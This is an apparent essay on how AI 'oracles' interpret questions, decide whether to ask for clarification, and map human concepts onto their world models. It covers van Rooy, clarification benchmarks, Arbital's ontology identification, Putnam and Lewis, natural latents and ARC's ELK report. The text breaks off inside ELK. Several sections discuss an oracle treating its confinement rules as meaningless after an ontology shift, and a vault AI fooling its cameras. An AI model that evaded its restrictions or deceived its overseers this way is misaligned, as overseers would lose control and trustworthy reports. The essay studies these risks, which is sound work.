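In van Rooy's newspaper example, the traveller can walk to the station or to the palace. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds: only the station sells Italian newspapers (*u*), only the palace does (*v*), or both do (*w*). If getting a newspaper is worth 1 to her and not getting one is worth 0, either walk has an expected utility of 2/3 before she asks. The answer "At the station" leaves open whether the palace sells them too, but she can now walk to the station and be sure of her newspaper, so the answer is worth 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The complete answer, "At the station and nowhere else", is also worth 1/3, because she would still walk to the station. Van Rooy's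 rule is that when two readings of a question are equally useful to the asker, the less demanding one is right. So she is asking for one place that sells Italian newspapers, not a list of all of them.

Someone who asks "Who was at the meeting?" usually wants a complete list. Suppose a secretary needs the names for the minutes, only Ann and Ben could have come, and all four possible lists are equally likely. A correct list has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. If she guesses, her expected utility is 1/4. The partial answer "Ann was there" leaves two possible lists and raises it to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. A complete answer raises it to 1, a gain of 3/4, so on van Rooy's account she is asking for everyone who came. But somebody who missed the meeting and wants to borrow some notes could ask the same question, and "Ann was" would answer it.

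The decision also determines how specific an answer has to be. Van Rooy repeats an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, in which Jill is about to step off a plane in Helsinki. A flight attendant asks if she knows where she is and is satisfied when she says "Helsinki". When she gives the same answer to a taxi driver as she steps out of his cab, he concludes that she doesn't really know where she is.

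The unstated domain works the same way. On van Rooy's account, someone who asks "Who will come to the concert?" is asking about exactly the people who could affect her decision, so she doesn't want the name of everyone in the audience. The teacher on the bus is presumably deciding whether to leave, so "everyone" means everyone she can't leave without.

So what a purely factual question means depends partly on the asker's goals. Where newspapers are sold in a town has nothing to do with what anyone wants, but whether "At the station" is a complete or partial answer depends on what the traveller is trying to do.

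One way to resist this conclusion is to say that the question always asks for a complete list, and that the asker's goals only determine when a partial answer is good enough. Van Rooy considers this view and rejects it, partly because of sentences like "John knows where he can buy an Italian newspaper", which is true if John knows one suitable place. If the question inside the sentence always asked for a complete list, the sentence would be false of nearly everyone. This seems right to me as linguistics, but the choice between the two views hardly matters for scoring an oracle.

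 A grader who holds either view still has to know about the newspaper before she can decide whether "At the station" deserves full marks.

The other option is for the oracle to always give the fullest possible answer and let the asker pick out what she needs. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which van Rooy applies to questions, gives this some support. If one question is at least as fine as another, a true answer to it is at least as useful on average, whatever the asker has to decide. So an oracle could ignore the asker's goals if reading the answer took no effort. But the finest question is "What is the world like?", and its complete answer is the list of atoms again. People need short answers, and nobody can shorten an answer sensibly without some idea of what it is for.

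Even choosing one place to mention takes some knowledge of the asker's preferences. Van Rooy points out that a person who asks where to buy Stephen King's books wants one of the best places, such as a nearby shop. A shop on another continent that stocks them would fit the words of the question equally well.

Van Rooy's theory has gaps. It takes the asker's decision as given, but a real hearer has to guess it. He also assumes that the question is fairly closely related to the decision. If the traveller only wants a newspaper to fill an hour before her train, "There's a good museum next door" might settle what she does without answering her question. The theory requires an oracle to know about the asker's goals but not to share them, just as a bookseller can direct a customer to a book he thinks is terrible.

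### When to answer and when to ask back

The oracle can sometimes ask a question instead of guessing what the person means. If it can ask "Do you want to swim?", it doesn't have to blend two answers about the lake into an unhelpful 67%.

Asking has a cost too, since it takes time and can be annoying. Suppose the oracle thinks that the asker wants to swim with probability 0.7 and that she wants to take wedding photos with probability 0.3. Answering the wrong question would cost her 10, in whatever units she cares about, and having to reply to a question would cost her 1. If the oracle answers the likelier reading, the expected loss is

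0.3 × 10 = 3.

This is more than 1, the loss from asking, so the oracle should ask. If she is carrying a towel and the probability of swimming is 0.95, the expected loss from answering is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should answer. In general, if the likelier reading has probability *p*, answering the wrong reading loses *L*, and asking loses *c*, the oracle should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. Here *L* is 10 and *c* is 1, so it should ask when *p* is below 0.9.

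The loss matters as much as the probability:

| Loss from answering the wrong question | Expected loss at *p* = 0.7 | Expected loss at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (answer) | 0.05 (answer) |
| 10 | 3 (ask) | 0.5 (answer) |
| 100 | 30 (ask) | 5 (ask) |

*L* depends on the asker's stakes, so an oracle can't get it from a dictionary or from its knowledge of lakes. Suppose someone asks "How much paracetamol can I give her?", and "her" probably means the asker's mother but could mean the asker's baby. Even a 5% chance of the wrong reading is too high. If the question is "What's her middle name?", a wrong guess does almost no harm. Both questions are about plain facts, but the oracle has to know how bad a mistake would be for the asker before it can decide whether to answer.

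The calculation assumes that the asker's reply will clear everything up. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that receive instructions, adds the loss that will probably remain after the reply. If that loss is 2.5 in the lake example, the total loss from asking is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and the oracle should answer straight away after all. *Value of Information* (2026) extends the rule to several possible questions. The system asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the loss from asking it, and stops when no question's benefit exceeds that loss.

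The oracle might also cover both readings by saying, "The water is fine for swimming, but there are bottles all over the shallows." If the extra words burden the asker by less than 1, this is better than either guessing or asking. Covering every reading works well when there are only two, but not when there are twenty.

People seem to make roughly these trade-offs. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four or eight drinks, split equally between two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one. When the menu was short and the customer's taste was unclear, participants tended to list everything. When the menu was long, they were more likely to ask a clarifying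 question if the customer's taste was unclear than if it was clear.

In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways to an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" With two cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking which cabinet rose by about 20 points out of 100, and a third cabinet made no further difference. When a mistake would do more damage, as when the job was to break down a door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only about 4 points. So the stakes affected people's ratings, but much less than whether there was any doubt about what was meant. The scenes were imaginary, and people might be more careful in real ones.

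### Whether language models ask or guess

Ambiguous questions are common. In 2020 Sewon Min and colleagues published AmbigQA, a dataset built from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Su and Cardie report that more than half of the questions had several plausible answers.

Su and Cardie gave 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 families. Most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always did so without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask.

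Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", but the evidence for the "knowing" is fairly weak. Many of the models also labeled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels everything ambiguous would identify every ambiguous question. The prompt also told the models to answer, which probably discouraged them from asking for clarification.

Sometimes the meaning of a question is clear but the asker has left out a fact. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. Nobody can work out how many she has now without knowing how many she started with. Li and colleagues built logic, planning and arithmetic problems that each lacked one fact, and had models pick a question to ask from a list. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91% of the arithmetic word problems, but only 50% of the logic problems and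 42% of the planning problems. Being able to solve the complete version of a logic problem hardly helped a model identify the missing fact.

In another test, models could say "not sure" when a problem lacked a fact. About 42% of the planning problems lacked one, but GPT-4o said "not sure" on 0.7% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 4.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

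Newer models still mostly guess unless something prompts them to ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports on 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant, more than half of which lacked critical information. Models ranging from 8 billion to over 120 billion parameters asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and the larger ones were not clearly better. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests some of the newest models as agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where users most often left a requirement unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

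Models are much better at asking for missing information when asking is an explicit option and the gap is easy to see. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 reports of patient-safety incidents, each missing a needed fact, and a command for requesting it. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked about once per case, as they should have. Several smaller models often skipped the question, and models that specialized in medicine almost never asked. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested models on data-science tasks. Under one set of instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous tasks in one group and on none of the clear ones. But under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked in another group, where the tasks didn't say how to measure success. The best models seem able to ask at the right time, but whether they do depends heavily on what information is missing and how the task is set up.

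A model that rarely asks for clarification isn't necessarily making a mistake. In ordinary chat a wrong guess is often easy to correct, because the user can say "No, I meant the other one", and by the calculation above the model should then guess. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, checked whether missing information mattered by removing details from long office, programming and tool-use tasks and running agents on the results. In 70 of the 285 versions they kept, the agents reliably worked out what was missing.

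In many of the others, guessing often failed. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task within three attempts when given all the details. With two details missing, it solved 39%, or 81% when it could ask a simulated user questions. The drop is partly a result of task selection, because Pu and colleagues deliberately included many versions that agents always failed. The recovery is better evidence that the model failed many tasks by not asking. They also found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, since agents often confidently assumed the wrong file.

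Medical questions have higher stakes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test in which four models saw only half of a user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8 still answered confidently in 6% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%, with GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in between. The test used only 50 conversations, and GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, so the ranking isn't reliable. But even a 6% rate would be worrying in a system that many patients used.

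Su and Cardie suspect that models guess partly because of how they are trained. Developers reward responses that human raters find helpful, and raters may prefer a plausible answer over a clarifying question. If so, developers could reduce the guessing by rewarding good questions. Asking more often wouldn't be enough, though, because many of the questions models ask are bad. Of the 609 questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Across attempts at the same task, four models did better when they had asked a question and five did worse.

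In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, which the users had no way of knowing, and all four attempts failed. The agent could have checked the website first and then asked whether figures for 2024 would do.

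## Matching human concepts to the oracle's model of the world

An oracle may work out that the man in the kitchen wants to know whether the pot holds enough drinkable coffee for a cup, but it still can't look up the answer if its world model has no entry for coffee. It has to find what in its world model corresponds to the human concept, a problem researchers call ontology identification. Coffee may be hard to find because it is a messy concept, but the problem also arises for concepts with exact scientific definitions.

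### Looking for diamonds

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification*, a technical tutorial by Yudkowsky on Arbital. It describes programmers who want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. An oracle that only has to say how much diamond is in a vault needs the same definition, and its builders face the same two difficulties.

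As Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains, the programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of or how the AI represents it. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but physicists might one day find something beneath the quarks. To look for the AI's representation of diamond, the programmers could show it graphite and a diamond through a webcam and watch which parts of its model become active. They would have to start again if the AI revised its model to save computing time.

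The second difficulty is worst in AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might predict its sensor readings, and gives most weight to short programs that have predicted well so far. The programmers can read a program's output, which is a forecast of what the webcam will show, but they have no general rule for working out the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program's inner workings. Asking about the webcam picture instead doesn't help, because a good photograph of a diamond would produce the same picture.

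The tutorial therefore imagines a version called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all in a form that the programmers can read. They know the atomic physics of about 1910 but nothing about nuclei, so every hypothesis is a universe made of simple atoms. Carbon atoms always have type 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms bonded to it. Counting diamond then takes a few lines of code:

```
count = 0
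for atom in model.atoms:
    if atom.type == 6 and types(atom.bonds) == [6, 6, 6, 6]:
        count = count + 1
report(count)
```

This works until the AI sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest one that still fits the evidence probably describes an enormous computer, built of 1910-style atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. In that hypothesis, the diamond in the vault is data in the computer's memory. An oracle running the code above would presumably find no type-6 atoms in the vault and report that there is no diamond there.

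The programmers would want the AI to do what chemists did when they decided that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons (and their electrons) all along. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and says nobody has even a candidate formula for solving it. One suggestion is to give the AI a model with several levels, much as an engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms only when choosing the alloy. Its concept of diamond could then start at the level of hard, sparkly stuff and stay there while the physics underneath changed. But the tutorial says nobody has worked out how to do probability theory with such a model.

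### What the old definition left open

Even if an AI switched smoothly to nuclear physics, the 1910 definition of diamond would leave unclear which kinds of carbon count. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but about 1% have seven neutrons and a tiny fraction have eight. Carbon with eight neutrons, called carbon-14, bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier and radioactive. The people who defined diamond had no view on whether carbon-14 counted, because nobody knew about neutrons yet.

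Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* settles this by stipulating that a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. That would suit a jeweller, but an archaeologist who dates charcoal by its carbon-14 needs the isotopes counted separately. More physics wouldn't show which of them had understood the old definition of carbon correctly, because both understandings worked equally well while nobody could tell the isotopes apart.

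The tutorial compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. In a country where nobody has ever seen a chimpanzee, everything people meet is clearly a person or clearly not, and "How many people live on that island?" seems to be a plain request for a number. Then explorers find chimpanzees on the island. Even if an oracle knew every fact about their brains and abilities, including that they feel empathy and lack recursive language, the way "people" had been used so far wouldn't settle whether to count them. Whoever extends the word has to decide what matters about people, which is a much bigger decision than how to treat carbon-14's extra neutrons.

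### If electrons turn out not to exist

Armstrong has a similar worry about the rules meant to keep an oracle in its box. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he writes that the oracle's builders must rule out the possibility that it discovers a new theory of physics, realizes that electrons don't exist, and concludes that its restrictions are meaningless. For example, if a rule forbids the oracle to send electrons out of the box except along the cable to the screen, and there are no electrons, then nothing the oracle does can break the rule.

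Armstrong has the same concern about time. An oracle that could redefine its clock might count a thousand years as one second. A rule about what may be done to someone with a microsecond left to live would then apply to anyone with less than about nine hours left. He admits this example is trivial, but many ordinary rules, such as a deadline for answering, depend on durations.

People seldom reason like this. When physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, people didn't conclude that tables don't exist. Part of the reason may be that, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam notes in *Realism and Reason*, earlier scientific theories are often limiting cases of later ones, so we can regard the earlier theories' terms as still referring to the same things. But an AI will carry its terms over in this way only if its design or training makes it do so.

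A commenter on Arbital's article objects that the whole difficulty comes from writing definitions by hand. For example, an AI that had learned what a programmer is could relearn the concept the same way after its model of physics changed, or the concept might adjust automatically along with its other beliefs. Armstrong partly agrees, saying that learned concepts are somewhat more robust to changes in ontology, though nobody can be sure how the oracle has internalized them.

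The objection seems right about AIXI-atomic. Nobody builds language models by listing types of atom, and a system that learned "diamond" from millions of ordinary uses probably wouldn't decide that diamonds had vanished because of a discovery about quarks. But learning from examples only helps where the examples settle what a word means, and they won't settle whether an unknown isotope counts.

### Translating between two small models

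de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, works out a procedure for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. He imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and whose programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it no longer knows what its goal requires. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An oracle with a question would be in the same position, since a goal gives a number to each state of the old model and a yes-or-no question does too (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no").

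His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ holds the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, *A*, holds the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method then goes like this:

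1. Define a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. It has to be probabilistic because a new state may have no exact counterpart.
2. Define a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse.
3. Require each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. So φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ, and φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ.
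4. Require the two models to predict similar sensor readings, so that *A*₀φ is close to *A*₁ and *A*₁φ⁻¹ is close to *A*₀.
5. Choose the two maps that come closest to meeting all these requirements together.

To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), which is zero when *Q* matches *P* exactly and grows as *Q* becomes a worse approximation. He adds up the divergences for all the columns of a matrix. The quantity to minimize is

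Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

(The paper prints an extra φ⁻¹ or φ in the last two terms. That is probably a misprint, because the matrices would then have the wrong sizes to multiply, so the formula above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best map it found appears below, with its effect on two questions about the old corridor. The first example rephrases de Blanc's goal as a question, and the second applies his map to a different question.

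| Cell in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | "Are you at the right end?" | "Are you in the third cell?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The question about the right end translates accurately, as most people would expect, but the question about the third cell does not. Even when an agent knows it is in that cell, the middle of the new corridor, the map gives "yes" a value of 0.496. Like the 67% for the clean lake, this number looks like doubt about the world but comes from a poor match between two sets of concepts. If the agent translates the middle cell into the old model and back again, it returns as the middle cell only 27.6% of the time, and more often as the second or fourth.

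De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors. The search also found several maps that no small change could improve, so a single run may stop at a poor one.

The method also deliberately ignores the labels on states and uses only how the states behave, which is sensible when nobody knows what the labels in the new model mean. But suppose one sealed jar holds honey and another holds sand, and none of the agent's actions or sensors can tell them apart. Swapping the jars in the map would not change its score, even though the difference matters a great deal to anyone asking where the honey is.

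### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam argued that the problem with the jars applies to language in general. If the only evidence for what words refer to is which sentences are true, the words could refer to almost anything.

Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates the argument with a picture of three words and five objects, but three objects are enough. Suppose the world contains only Nana, who is a cat, and a cherry on a saucer. Now replace each object with another throughout the language, putting the cherry in place of Nana, the saucer in place of the cherry, and Nana in place of the saucer:

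| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | The cherry |
| "cat" | Applies to Nana | Applies to the cherry |
| "cherry" | Applies to the cherry | Applies to the saucer |
| "saucer" | Applies to the saucer | Applies to Nana |
| "is on" | Relates the cherry to the saucer | Relates the saucer to Nana |

"Nana is a cat" is still true, because "Nana" now names the cherry and "cat" applies to it. "A cherry is on a saucer" is also still true, because "cherry" now applies to the saucer, "saucer" applies to Nana, and the new "on" relation holds between them. "Nana is on a saucer" was false and stays false.

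The same thing happens with any number of objects. Let π be a one-to-one swap of objects. A sentence of the form "*a* is *F*" is true on the usual interpretation if the object named *a* is among the things that are *F*. On the swapped interpretation, it is true if π of that object is among the π-images of those things. Because π is one-to-one, these conditions always agree. Sentences with "not", "and", "every" and "some" get their truth values from simpler ones, so their truth values also match on the two interpretations. Even if an oracle answered a million questions correctly, nobody could tell from the answers alone which interpretation it was using.

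Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that he meant this result of his argument to count against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world and the truth about it are independent of human minds. He later gave up the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

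For an oracle, a perfect swap of what words refer to would be harmless. Putnam's version covers every possible situation, so each sentence stays true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Someone who asks whether there is a cat in the garden gets the right answer, whatever "cat" refers to inside the machine. The interpretation map only has to match whole questions to the right propositions.

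The dangerous maps agree on every question in the answer key but disagree on later ones. If gemmologists inspected every stone in the key before 2027, the key fits a map on which "diamond" means diamond, but it equally fits one on which "diamond" means diamond for stones inspected before 2027 and quartz for all others. Philosophers call such concepts grue-like, after an invented colour word that switches from green to blue in a similar way. A more worrying candidate is "whatever a gemmologist would call a diamond", which fits the key because gemmologists wrote it. An oracle that learned this meaning would repeat gemmologists' mistakes, calling a piece of glass a diamond even if its own model correctly represented it as glass. This is the main difficulty in training a system to answer from its own model.

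### Lewis's reply

The best-known reply to Putnam is *Putnam's Paradox*, by the philosopher Lewis (1984). Lewis agrees that if words refer to whatever makes our theories true, they could refer to almost anything, so he concludes that something else must also help determine what they refer to. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he proposes that some things and classes are more eligible to be referred to than others, because their boundaries match real similarities and differences in nature.

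Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, the class of green things is less eligible than either, and the class of grue things is less eligible still. Even an object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is somewhat eligible, though less so than many others. Countless classes whose members have nothing to do with one another are the least eligible. The basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible, and everything else is less eligible the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to them. The right interpretation best balances making people's theories true against giving their words eligible referents. "Cat" refers to cats because the swapped interpretation, which fits the sentences equally well, uses far less eligible classes.

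Putnam had already objected to proposals of this kind. If Lewis adds "words refer to natural classes" to his theory, he only adds another sentence, and a swap can reinterpret "natural" along with the other words. Lewis replies that an interpretation must satisfy the constraint whether or not anyone has stated it as a sentence.

A programmer who worried that an oracle would take "diamond" to mean quartz after 2027 could add "By 'diamond' we mean diamond, even after 2027" to the training data. But a system that already understood the word that way could interpret the new sentence to fit. She would do better to make the learning method favor simple, natural concepts, so that it never learns the strange one. Most machine learning methods already favor such concepts to some degree, which is presumably one reason language models don't change what they mean by a word on a particular date.

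Lewis's reply works better for diamond than for coffee. Diamond has a short definition in terms of atoms, but a definition of drinkable coffee in terms of quarks would be very long, and there are simpler concepts similar to it. One is "hot brown water with caffeine in it", which includes tea. The examples would have to rule these out one by one, and the most natural candidate would sometimes be the wrong one. There is also some doubt about whether Lewis's ranking exists. He reports that Putnam called his talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". A builder can leave that dispute open, but she needs the machine's idea of a simple concept to be close to the asker's.

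### When one mind's concepts can be computed from another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two minds with different models are guaranteed to share a concept. The two minds, Alice and Bob, each explain their observations using latent variables, which are things they don't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent variables can be computed from Bob's, even though she doesn't know what his are and they may be completely different from hers.

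It assumes that Alice and Bob agree on some way of picking out two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything the two sets might show. It also assumes that Alice's latent variable and Bob's each fully explain the connection between the sets. Once Alice knows the value of her variable, she can learn nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁, and the same is true for Bob with his variable. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

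Given these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to work out its value. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

Temperature is the standard example. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two chunks of gas, some distance apart, in a closed container at equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the remaining details of one chunk give almost no information about the other, so temperature also mediates between them.

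Bob's variable mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it must contain all the information they share. If each set alone determines the value of Alice's variable, that value is part of the shared information, so Bob's variable must determine it as well. Conversely, Bob may use any variable that mediates, including *X*₁ itself, since someone who already knows *X*₁ can't learn anything more from it. For Alice's guarantee to hold in that case, her variable must be computable from *X*₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from *X*₂ alone.

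Few real concepts meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but it still holds approximately when the errors are small. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If she has seen only the second batch, her uncertainty about the result of the first averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about twice that uncertainty, 0.12 bits, about the result of the first batch.

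This may help de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal. Suppose its old and new theories predict the same measurements in two parts of the gas, and something in the new theory explains what those measurements have in common. Then the old concept of temperature can be computed from it, even if the new theory never mentions atoms. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to test whether their concepts are likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet.

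A concept that fails the redundancy condition isn't guaranteed to have a translation. Suppose Alice's variable is the temperature plus the exact position of one molecule in the left-hand chunk. It still mediates, but the right-hand chunk gives no information about that molecule, and Bob could leave it out and predict both chunks just as well. Alice therefore can't count on a translation for every model Bob might have, though one may still exist if his model happens to keep track of the molecule.

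Whether a concept passes the test also depends on which parts of the world the test covers. If Ann is saving a pot of coffee for Ben, her memory and the note she stuck on the lid both show this, but the coffee itself doesn't. So "saved for Ben" may be nearly a natural latent over her memory and the note. Concepts that involve people's purposes could therefore pass if the oracle models people as well as the coffee.

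In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to divide the universe into parts that people didn't know existed. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that minds tend to arrive at similar concepts. For example, babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell also mention signs of shared concepts inside trained neural networks. The two views are partly compatible, because Bob's variables can include much that Alice has never thought of and still determine hers.

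For oracles, the theorem's weakest assumption is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, because people consult an oracle for better predictions than their own. The theorem only requires agreement about some pair of observations, so it could cover coffee, temperature and much of everyday life, but it is least useful on subjects where the oracle knows much more than people do. It also doesn't show how to translate one agent's concepts into the other's. Someone could know that "temperature" can be computed from a billion numbers inside a machine without knowing which computation to use, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents still have to work out which words go with which latent variables.

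### One match, several or none

A search for a human concept in an oracle's world model can end in three ways. The first is a clean match, as with temperature or the right-hand end of the corridor. Someone still has to find the match and get the oracle to use it, but there is a definite right answer.

Sometimes several candidates fit everything people have said so far. Lewis accepts this and gives the example of "mass" as Newton used it, which he takes from the philosopher Hartry Field. Modern physics has two quantities Newton could have meant: rest mass, which stays the same however fast an object moves, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. For a one-tonne car on a motorway, the two differ by about five billionths of a gram, so an oracle could use either without misleading a driver. For a particle at 99% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is seven times rest mass, so a physicist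 who asks for "the mass" needs to know which quantity the oracle is reporting.

An oracle that can list the candidates can check whether they give different answers to the question. It can answer if they agree, and otherwise should say that they differ or ask which is meant. Arbital similarly advises that an AI with a goal should refer the choice to its programmers instead of acting on a weighted mixture of the candidates. The article adds that this could fail if the AI's definition of a programmer mentioned carbon atoms and it could now find only quantum fields. An oracle is slightly better off, since it can display a question on its screen without deciding what a programmer is. But it can't find out whether the asker is a jeweller or an archaeologist by learning more physics.

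Finally, a human concept may match nothing in the oracle's model. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If one of them asked an oracle which of three logs contained the most phlogiston, nothing in a modern model of the logs would correspond to his word. It would be true to answer that none of them contains any. But if he was choosing firewood, it would help him more to hear that phlogiston doesn't exist and that the oak log will give the most heat.

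Armstrong's imagined oracle treats electrons as nonexistent, like phlogiston. That would nearly always be a mistake, because any theory that replaced electrons would have to explain why circuits, chemical bonds and old television sets behave as if electrons existed. Such a theory would almost certainly include something similar enough to be called electrons. On Lewis's view, a detective's name "Jack the Ripper" can refer to whoever best fits the detective's description, even if the fit is imperfect.

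How closely a human concept must match something in the oracle's model is partly a matter of judgement, even for concepts based on phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". If a doctor of his time asked an oracle where to get some for a patient who couldn't breathe, the oracle should tell the doctor where to find oxygen.

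## Training a system to report what it knows in human terms

De Blanc found a map between his two corridors with a simple computer search, because he could list every state of both. Nobody can list every state of a large neural network or say which ones correspond to coffee. But people can answer many questions about coffee, so a developer might try to teach the system the map by example. She would ask it questions she can answer herself, reward it when its answers match hers, and hope that it stays truthful on questions she can't check.

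Latent knowledge is information that a system uses to make its predictions but doesn't reveal in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for ways to do this and for ways the training could fail. ARC studies AI safety mostly through theory. In its announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, it describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

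### A diamond and a camera

The report's main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and machines. It is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's central component, a predictor, uses recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out the corresponding actions. The vault acts on the world, so it isn't an oracle, but an oracle that predicts more than it shows would raise the same problem.

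Footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks the same if a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy or hacked the camera to play a recording. Installing more cameras might not solve this, because a sufficiently capable security system might find plans that fool them all. Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from that system.

If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, something in its internal state must reflect the hacking. The report therefore adds a second component, the reporter, which reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, the owners could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI might sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways anyone would notice. People then ask questions whose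 answers they are sure of and grade the reporter's answers.

### Why the same answers fit two different reporters

Let *b* be the footage before the vault acts, *a* its actions and *v* the footage afterwards. From these the predictor forms an internal state *z*, its picture of what happened. A person who has seen *b*, *a* and *v* asks a question *q*, and the reporter *R* answers it from *z*. The person then gives the answer a penalty ℓ, which is zero for a good answer and positive for a bad one. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce

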